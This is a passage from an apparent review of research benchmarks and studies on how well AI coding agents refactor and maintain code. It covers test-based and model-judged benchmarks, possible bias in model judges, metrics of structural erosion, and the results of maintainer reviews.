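Tests written for the new structure can detect when an agent has left the repository unchanged. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests for 170 large refactorings in seven programming languages. The refactorings come from commits in which the developer changed the tests along with the code, so the new tests can call functions that don't exist until the refactoring is done. Experts also rewrote the task descriptions and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. But such tests will usually still pass if an agent adds the new functions and leaves the old ones in place.

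The best score in the August 2026 paper was 41.2%, by GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands harness. The same model scored 21.8% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. That gap is nearly as large as the one in OpenHands between GPT-5.2 and the worst model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 19.4%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that incomplete refactoring is the main way agents fail. Their evidence is that 90% of the patches from two agents changed about ten files or fewer, while 90% of the developers' patches changed about 20 or fewer. This fits the SWE Atlas results, but a file count alone is weak evidence, because a good refactoring can change fewer files than the developer did. Some of the files they say agents missed were documentation, and leaving documentation unchanged would not normally make a test fail.

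*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) creates refactoring tasks by adding design flaws to good code. A coding agent planted 294 flaws, such as a class with far too many responsibilities, in seven well-known Python projects while keeping the tests passing. Other agents then had to repair the flaws. Planting the flaws guarantees that each task has a real flaw and a known good answer, which using commits from public projects can't guarantee.

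In the June 2026 results, the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness, passed the tests on 94% of tasks but scored only 50 out of 100 for removing the flaw. Agents did especially badly on flaws spread over many files. One type of flaw involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands changed only 2.7. Some failures were due to a 20-minute time limit, so the scores may understate what the agents could do with more time.

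The benchmark by Lin and colleagues is probably still partly contaminated. They say it avoids contamination because the flawed code is new, but the right answers are the original code of projects such as NumPy and pandas, which most models have very likely seen in training.

Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, collected 1,099 Java refactorings of six standard types, such as extracting part of a long method into a new one. They compile the agent's code, run the tests, and then use a program called RefactoringMiner, instead of a model judge or hand-written rules, to check whether the requested type of refactoring has taken place. RefactoringMiner compares the structure of the code before and after, and gives the same answer every time. In earlier tests, 99% of the refactorings it reported were real, and it found 94% of those present.

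This reliability comes with a narrow scope. RefactoringMiner can confirm that an agent extracted a method, but not that the new method makes sense or that extracting it was a good idea. The tasks are also small. Thillen and colleagues count 1.1 affected files per task on average.

Even so, in the February 2026 results, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on only 39.4% of refactorings that combined two types, such as extracting a method and then moving it to another class. Thillen and colleagues say GPT-5.1 Codex reached 75% on the same benchmark. If both figures come from the same runs, the agent must have passed about 82% of the single-step tasks.

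### How far to trust a model judge

Rubrics and audits can cover faults that are hard to describe as a pattern, but they depend on a model reading the code correctly. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models' judgments with people's on 200 rubric items. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, followed by GPT-5 at 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.78. All three scores are far higher than the 0.185 for the model that judged agents' claims about their own work, probably because "does the controller call this function?" is an easier question than whether a long log supports a vague claim.

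If about half the items deserved a yes, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the judge and the human disagreed on roughly six items in 100. At that rate, a task with 14 required items would more often than not contain at least one disputed verdict, although many of these disputes wouldn't change the final result. The 200 items covered questions about codebases and test writing as well as refactoring, so agreement on refactoring alone could be higher or lower.

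As a judge, Opus 4.5 graded each item in a set of codebase questions five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. This rules out much random variation in grading those questions, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, since a judge that always misread a certain kind of patch would be just as consistent.

#### An Anthropic model grading Anthropic's agents

Claude models had the three highest scores on the SWE Atlas refactoring leaderboard in June, and the judge is also a Claude model. A judge might give higher scores to code written in a style like its own, even if nobody intended that.

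Even a very small bias in the judge could matter, because an agent must meet every required item to pass a task. In the earlier example, an agent that met each of 14 items 95% of the time passed 49% of tasks. If a lenient judge raised the rate for each item to 96%, the agent would pass 56%. A bias of one percentage point per item could therefore produce most of the ten-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

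The agreement figures pool patches by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so they show how often the judge differed from people but not whose patches benefited. The comparison between judges gives a reason to look further. On 1,306 items, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other more closely (0.84) than either did with Claude Opus 4.6 (about 0.74). This isn't evidence of favouritism, since Opus may be stricter or more accurate, but changing the judge would change some verdicts. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to state the judge's exact version and compare only scores from the same judge. That makes the comparison consistent but doesn't remove any bias in the judge.

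Hong and colleagues tested their graders for favouritism. Their migration judge, an OpenAI model, accepted 57% of OpenAI models' submissions and 73% of other models' submissions. These rates alone are weak evidence against favouritism, because the OpenAI submissions may have been worse, and a biased judge could still have accepted too many of them.

Their analysis of the agents that searched for differences in behaviour is more convincing. The two that ran on Claude Opus 5 found a fault in 41% of submissions by Opus and 65% of the others. The remaining four found faults in 17% and 29% of the same two groups, so the rate for Opus was lower by about the same proportion. The most likely explanation is that the Opus submissions had fewer faults, rather than that the Opus agents favoured them. One of the four also ran on a Claude model, so the comparison isn't completely independent of Anthropic,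 but it does compare different graders on the same work.

People also checked the migration judge on 156 submissions and agreed with it on 140, for a kappa of 0.795. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the judge rejected a migration that the person accepted. Only one person graded each submission, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed.

Scale AI could run a similar test on SWE Atlas by having a GPT model and a Gemini model regrade all the stored patches, then checking whether Claude agents lose more marks than other agents when the judge changes. People would need to grade a sample of the items the judges disagree on, since a GPT judge could have its own bias.

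Lin and colleagues ran a simpler check on their judge by having it score the original, unspoiled code. The code scored between 96 and 99 out of 100 on each of four measures, so the judge can recognise a complete repair. The check doesn't show how accurately the judge scores partial repairs, which are what agents usually produce.

Asking for evidence makes any judge's verdicts easier to check. Hong and colleagues required their judge to support every failing verdict with evidence that others could verify. For a leftover copy of the discount rule, that evidence could be a file name and a line number.

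## What happens when agents build on their own earlier work

The old copy of the discount rule in `print_quote` does no harm until the shop raises the discount threshold to 150. If the next developer or agent edits only the shared function, a quote for an order of 120 will show a discount that the invoice doesn't include.

The leftover copy has made the code less maintainable. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with human developers, defines maintainability, following the ISO 25010 standard, as how effectively and efficiently a product can be modified. A score for a single patch gives only indirect evidence of this, so researchers have to let a developer or an agent change the code again. Some have tracked a program's structure as an agent keeps extending it. Others have given an agent the same new task on two versions of a codebase and compared how often it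 succeeds. The results of these two approaches seem at first to disagree.

### Worsening structure in SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) divides 36 programming problems into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version would have a lot to rewrite.

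The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, and the tests are hidden, so the agent has to choose its own design and then build on it.

#### The two formulas

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function can branch. The function `discounted_total` has a single `if`, so its complexity is 2. Each function then gets a mass:

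> mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

> erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `process_order` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| `print_invoice` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `load_prices` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only `process_order` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120 ÷ 160, or 75%. If the agent adds gift cards by writing 44 more lines and six more branches into `process_order`, the function's complexity rises to 18, its mass rises to 18 × 12 = 216, and erosion rises to 84%. If the agent instead puts gift cards in a separate 49-line function with a complexity of 7, erosion falls to 57%.

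Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 30 that match a rule, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%.

#### Results

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options, each with its own copy of the same pair of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a helper function.

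The programs also failed many tests. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at only 14.8% of checkpoints. No model solved a whole problem.

For comparison, the team measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history:

| | Average verbosity | Average erosion | Share in which erosion rose |
|---|---|---|---|
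| Agents | 0.44 | 0.68 | 77% of runs |
| Human repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 | 53% of histories |

The verbosity comparison may be biased against agents. The team based its 137 rules partly on wasteful patterns it had seen in agents' code, so the rules might miss bad habits that are more common among people. This bias can't explain the erosion figures, which don't use the rules. It also can't explain why verbosity grew during a run, because duplication nearly doubled while the density of rule matches rose by only 0.3%.

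A bigger weakness is that nobody gave human developers the same 36 problems. The agents were writing new command-line tools and small services in a few large steps, while many of the repositories were mature projects that people had been tidying for years. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint as between sampled commits, but the amount of work in a checkpoint may be very different from the amount between two commits. The finding that agents' code got worse by these measures in most runs doesn't depend on the comparison with human repositories.

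#### Whether the formulas measure maintainability

Cutting `process_order` in half at an arbitrary line would leave two functions with complexities of about 6 or 7. Erosion would drop from 75% to zero, though the code might be harder to follow than before. A long function that handles 15 simple cases in sequence counts as highly complex, but most developers could read it easily. Structural metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, but their construct validity depends on whether code with high scores is harder to change.

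In one experiment, the team gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, although both still tended to rise during a run. The share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. We would expect the opposite if lower erosion made later checkpoints much easier. The other two models passed slightly fewer checkpoints or the same number.

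This is only weak evidence against the metrics. The prompt may have distracted the models from the task, and the baseline is each model's best run with the plain prompt, which makes the drop look larger. The result still shows that code can improve a lot on both formulas without becoming easier for the same agent to extend.

### Uncaught mistakes in BOBA-Bench

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) designed their study around the question of cause. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent gets each request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check the work after every request, but the agent never learns the result. If the agent submits work that fails the tests for that request, the failure counts as a silent miss, and the agent still gets the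 next request.

Ten agents, all run in the same simple harness, produced final code that passed every hidden test in 51% of chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 worst with 39%. The average was about 40% under a stricter standard, which requires that every request succeed the first time and that no working feature break at any point.

#### How small failure rates add up

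An agent that is good at single requests can still get such results. If it succeeds at 97% of requests and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing 20 without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 95% per request, the chance is about 36%.

This simple model fits the strict results well. Cuadron and Gupta put each agent's average rate of first failures into the formula, and it predicted the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points for all ten agents.

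If an agent's code became steadily harder to extend, the failure rate should rise along the chain. Among chains with no failure so far, the average rate across the ten agents rose slightly, from 3.7% per request in the first five requests to 5.3% in the last five. But each new request also comes with more existing features to break, and some requests are harder than others, so this rise could be unrelated to the structure of the code.

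#### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

To test the effect of authorship directly, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two codebases, the developers' and the agent's own. The agent had built its own by retrying each earlier request until the hidden tests passed. Across 11 models, success was on average one point lower on the agent's code. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 5, at 3.6 points, and it didn't grow consistently with the number of earlier requests. However, each model failed to build a codebase that passed the hidden tests in 40 to 64 projects, so the comparison leaves out many of the projects agents found hardest.

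Uncaught mistakes had a much bigger effect. For three models, the researchers took requests that came straight after a silent miss and also had the model attempt them on the developers' code:

| Share of requests that failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| On the agent's code, after a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

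Only failures of the new request's own tests count here, not failures inherited from the earlier request. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear.

Agents also broke working code, which was the most common kind of first failure. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change a set of decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for anything it should preserve, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that it could redesign them. GPT-5.6 had written that commit itself, in a conversation it could no longer see. After the redesign, two tests from the earlier request failed.

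Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this hardly helped. Submissions that followed a passing test run missed their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. But the benchmark never shows agents the hidden tests from earlier requests, whereas a well-run project keeps its tests and runs them after every change. When the researchers let agents see those earlier tests, success on the next request rose by four to five points for the two models with clean data, and rose on both foundations.

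Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault either. A model that re-examined suspicious cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The 51% therefore probably underestimates what agents could do in a project with fair, visible tests.

#### Reviewing the work and reporting a failure

A second agent could look for mistakes that would otherwise go uncaught. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half correct and half wrong, and let the models write and run tests. The models' judgments were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

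These were hard cases, since the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it. Some may also have failed only because of an unfairly strict test that no reviewer could have known about. So 53% doesn't measure how well models review ordinary code, but it is a poor result for anyone who wants one agent to catch mistakes that another has missed.

A reliable outside signal helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent once that verification had failed, without saying why, and let it attempt one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. A fresh start on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the message itself. Once the agent had repaired a mistake, the next request succeeded about as often as it did on verified code.

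The repairs led to a working feature breaking at some point in three to nine more chains out of every 100. For the two models tested, telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that something was wrong.

The message came from hidden tests that a real user wouldn't have, but a user who tried the feature and saw it fail could send much the same message. The user wouldn't have to be right every time, since rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points in a trial with two models.

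### The same task on two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reached a similar conclusion with the SWE-Maintain benchmark, which has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Tests of five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

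Agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often on their own code. When Pan and colleagues also required all the earlier tests to pass, success fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6%. They then separated the pairs according to the state of the agent's code at the start:

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests already failed | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
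| All earlier tests passed | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% success rate is low partly because an agent had to repair every inherited fault to count as successful, even though it wasn't asked to. But agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone when they started from their own failing code. When their code passed all the earlier tests, they did as well starting from it as from the developers' code.

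In a project called `python_unidiff`, an agent repeated a mistake from one task in the next. It first had to write a function that reads a piece of text as if it were a file. The function dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task needed similar logic, and the agent found its own faulty version and copied it. The agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead.

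Code can count as "failing" in this study without being badly written. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task started without a feature it might need. In another 26%, the tests failed with errors such as missing names, and the agent may have chosen a different name from the one the developers used. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the code ran but gave wrong results, the agents' disadvantage on the new task shrank to 4.4 points.

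### When the tests pass and the next task still fails

*CodeThread* is harder to reconcile with these findings. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrote them, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then attempted the original benchmark task on either this rewritten code or the human original.

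Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points, even though that code passed its tests. The SWE-Maintain result would suggest no disadvantage in that case. The average drop was 8.2 points when the second task was a refactoring, against 4.1 for bug fixes. The refactoring average comes from only 70 tasks with one run each per model, and one of the four models, GPT-5, did slightly better on agents' code.

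Patel and colleagues then examined the tasks where an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Standard measures of the first patch's complexity or length did not predict which version would lead to success. However, a change in how the code handled bad input or errors multiplied the odds that only the human version would lead to success by 1.83. In the shop, for example, the original function might raise an error when an order has no prices, while the agent's version returns a total of zero. If no existing test includes an empty order, both versions pass, and the difference matters only when a later feature relies on the error.

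This looks more like an undetected change in behaviour than untidy code, but such changes explain only part of the gap. A model judge linked about a fifth of the failures on agents' code to them, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause of about three-quarters. The human originals also come from public projects that the models may have seen in training, which could have made that code easier to work with.

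### Whether the findings conflict

| Benchmark | What it compares | What it can detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | An agent's program at successive checkpoints | Growing duplication and oversized functions | Whether these make the next change harder |
| BOBA-Bench | The next request on human code, verified agent code and agent code with a silent miss | The cost of building on a mistake | Structural problems that appear only in larger projects |
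| SWE-Maintain | The same task after the developers' changes and after the agent's | The cost of inherited test failures | Damage that takes more than two changes to build up |
| CodeThread | The same task on human code and an agent's rewrite | Differences that existing tests don't catch | Damage that builds up over several changes |

SlopCodeBench is consistent with the other three. An agent's functions can get longer and more repetitive while most of its later failures come from unnoticed bugs. SlopCodeBench has no run in which an agent starts a late checkpoint from clean code, so its falling success rates can't show which problem was responsible. Unnoticed bugs clearly contributed, since GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, nearly double its score when they counted.

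The other benchmarks also leave little room for structural problems to develop. In SWE-Maintain, a typical patch written by a developer changes 17 lines in one file, and an agent builds on at most two earlier changes. BOBA-Bench has longer chains, but many of its projects start with only a few hundred lines of code. Neither benchmark closely resembles a large product that agents have changed daily for two years.

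Pan and colleagues tested whether six structural metrics of the earlier patch predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. None did, but this is weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, because the pairs they analysed included only 36 such failures. For the complexity of the changed code, the interval runs from about a tenth of the odds of failure to five times the odds, so the study could have missed even a large effect.

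CodeThread conflicts with the two studies that found that code that passes its tests hardly hinders the next agent. The difference may largely come from how much the tests cover. BOBA-Bench requires the agent's code to pass tests of each new feature the agent has added, while CodeThread relies on existing tests of functions the agent has rewritten. CodeThread also uses older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Most likely, well-tested code by current agents hinders the next agent little over a few changes, and passing the tests is a weaker assurance when they cover less.

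### Code that people have to change

All of these benchmarks use an agent to make the later change, but Borg and colleagues used people. Their preregistered experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend one of these solutions without AI.

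The new developers took about as long on code written with AI help as on code written without it, and their finished code scored about the same for quality. In the first phase, using AI had cut the median completion time by 30.7%. So at least on this task, saving time with AI didn't noticeably slow down the next developer or lower the quality of their code.

The experiment couldn't rule out a modest difference, and it covered only one application and one handover. Only the second phase was randomised. The people who used AI in the first phase already preferred to, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their code. Many participants also took breaks, and the researchers mostly relied on those participants' self-reported times. Above all, the experiment took place in late 2024, when a typical assistant completed lines or answered questions while a developer controlled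 the design, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent has written over 20 requests without supervision.

Code that is hard for people isn't necessarily as hard for agents. An agent can read a 240-line function in one step and search a whole repository for copies of a rule, while a person has to keep track of the function's branches and may not think to search. When agents in SWE-Maintain solved a task on both histories, they typically used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on their own code, so they weren't working much harder to understand it. But a developer may remember why a function returns zero or can ask a colleague, while an agent in a fresh conversation has only the code, the tests and the project's history.

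Some faults would trouble both, such as the forgotten copy of the discount rule or a function that hides an error.

An agent's success in building on its own code is therefore weak evidence that the code is fit for people to read. The direct test would be to have developers extend code that agents had written over many requests. Patel and colleagues considered a version in which people did the second task, but left it out because it would have meant recruiting too many developers.

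## What human reviewers and public repositories show

Maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, can object to faults that no test or rubric covers. METR has asked some maintainers to review agents' patches under controlled conditions. Other researchers have examined public repositories to see what agents' patches contain and how projects change after adopting an agent.

### METR's maintainer study

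METR published its study in March 2026 in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers could accept each patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them where the patches came from.

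The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR reported each model's result as a share of that figure:

> adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Adjustment raises the maintainer score to 50%, which reduces the gap between tests and maintainers from 26 points to 10. It does not change the 60% test score because all the human patches pass the tests.

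Across the five models, the adjusted gap averaged 24 points (95% interval roughly 19 to 30), and the raw gap was 35. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, which could be unfair to agents because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. But when METR checked 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would have merged.

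Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. More of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on quality.

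METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a first review. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. The tasks were small, with human patches averaging about 17 changed lines, so the study is weak evidence about large refactorings.

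### How much human reviewers disagree

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an agent with a raw score of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers' objections to the human patches were mostly minor. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR applied that easier standard to the agents too, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. So the maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain most of the gap.

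METR had only one maintainer review each patch, so we can't tell how often two maintainers would have disagreed about the same patch. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's large gap may reflect one strict reviewer.

People can disagree badly even when they have a written procedure. In *VeeReview* (2026), raters examined 25 pull requests and judged whether each thing a pull request built had a matching check. Their overall kappa was 0.154, and no pair of raters exceeded 0.184, well below the minimum of 0.61 the study had set. Depending on whose labels were used, the difference between agents' and people's pull requests ranged from 2 points in one direction to 19 in the other. These raters weren't deciding whether to merge anything, so maintainers judging their own projects may agree more often.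 Still, the results of a study with one reviewer per patch could depend partly on who the reviewer was.

Hiding whether a patch came from a person or an AI removes one cause of inconsistency between reviews. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers' reasons for flagging a pull request ranged from failed builds to a feeling that it looked AI-generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could come from distrust of AI or from worse code, and hiding the source would remove only the effect of distrust. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source of some patches from their style, or recognised human patches that their project had merged.

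### Newer models and maintainers' criteria

METR's list of notes up to mid-November 2026 includes no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", and a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining marks.

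In one task, the agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the other lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so, as with the leftover discount rule, the fault does no harm until somebody changes the code. If a developer later made `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of the warning would go there.

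Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The scores include marks for style and readability, so a mergeable patch can get less than 100%, and Opus 5.5's 45.5% is not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. Tests and a model judge apply the criteria, and no maintainer reads the patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The benchmark has no human baseline like METR's 68%. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

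Maintainers' accounts of recent AI patches vary. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that the database project Apache DataFusion still gets a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats only a symptom. The project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, involve AI. But he says AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. These are two people's impressions of projects that attract different contributors, so they don't show which experience is more typical.

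### How agents refactor in public repositories

The current version of *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36.6% of agents' refactorings are mixed in with other work. People sometimes cite 53.9%, which comes from an early version of the study.

The study covers 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) from 12,256 pull requests to open-source Java projects. About 89% of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, so the findings mostly describe that agent as it was in 2025. The researchers used RefactoringMiner, which also checked the Java refactorings in SWE-Refactor, to identify each refactoring. They then searched the commit messages for words that indicated an intention to refactor.

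| | Early version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Refactorings found | 15,451 | 51,412 |
| Share in commits that don't mention refactoring | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| Share confined to the inside of a method (human figure: 24.4%) | 35.8% | 27.6% |
| Share that change only names or interfaces visible to other code (human figure: 54.9%) | 43.0% | 52.4% |

Both versions cover the same number of commits, but the current one counts more than three times as many refactorings. In the early version, agents seemed more likely than people to make small edits inside methods and to avoid changes that affect other code. In the current version, agents differ from people by only about three points on each measure.

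Even the 36.6% only roughly measures how often agents mix refactoring with other work. A commit might contain only refactoring even if its message doesn't mention it. A commit whose message mentions refactoring might also fix a bug, and a language model judged that bug fixing was the main purpose of 11.4% of those commits.

Mixed commits are harder to review because a reviewer has to check a new feature and an unrelated restructuring at once. But people make them too, and *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that human developers refactor more often than agents when fixing reported issues. So the 36.6% figure alone isn't evidence that agents are less disciplined than people.

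#### What the refactorings were for, and whether they helped

The agents' most common refactorings were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). A language model classified the purpose of each commit that mentioned refactoring, and labeled 52.5% as maintainability and 28.1% as readability. It labeled only 1.1% as removing duplication, the purpose of the discount example, compared with 13.7% in a survey of Microsoft developers. This comparison is weak because it sets survey answers against labels on commits. "Maintainability" was also a catch-all category that may have included some commits that removed duplication.

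Horikawa and colleagues also counted code smells before and after each commit that mentioned refactoring. Code smells are patterns that often indicate a design problem, such as a very long method. The median change was zero, but the average count fell, so a small number of commits removed many smells.

Class size improved a little, with the median class becoming about 15 lines shorter among refactorings that changed both a method's interface and its contents. The researchers measured individual classes, not project totals, so some of the improvement may be code that moved elsewhere. For example, when an agent splits a large class in two, the original gets shorter even if the project as a whole gets longer.

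These results are also weak evidence that the refactorings were useless. A clearer variable name can help the next reader a lot without changing any of these measures. The study didn't check whether the refactorings preserved behaviour.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

A study of individual patches can miss effects that build up across a project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looks for these effects in 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dates each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file.

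Active, growing projects may be more likely to adopt Cursor, and their code would probably have become more complex even without it. So the researchers matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had no sign of Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar age, activity and recent growth. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If an adopting project went from 100 code warnings to 150 while similar projects went from 100 to 115, they would attribute only the increase from 115 to 150, about 30%, to Cursor.

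The calculation estimates what each adopting project's monthly figures would have been without Cursor and compares those estimates with the real figures. It assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval (calculated from the standard errors) |
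|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but after that neither commits nor lines added showed a significant gain. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

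Much of the decline in quality seems to come from having more code. The complexity measure covers the whole codebase, so it tends to rise as a project grows. In a second analysis with stronger controls for growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%, much less than the 41.6% in the first analysis.

The duplication result may also miss leftover code from a bad refactoring. The checker usually reports a repeated block only if it has at least 10 statements or 100 tokens, so it wouldn't report two copies of the shop's discount rule.

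The reason the speed gain faded is less clear. He and colleagues found that rising complexity and warnings slowed later work, but they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically and then used it less. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how many people kept using it. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study can't show how Cursor compares with using no AI.

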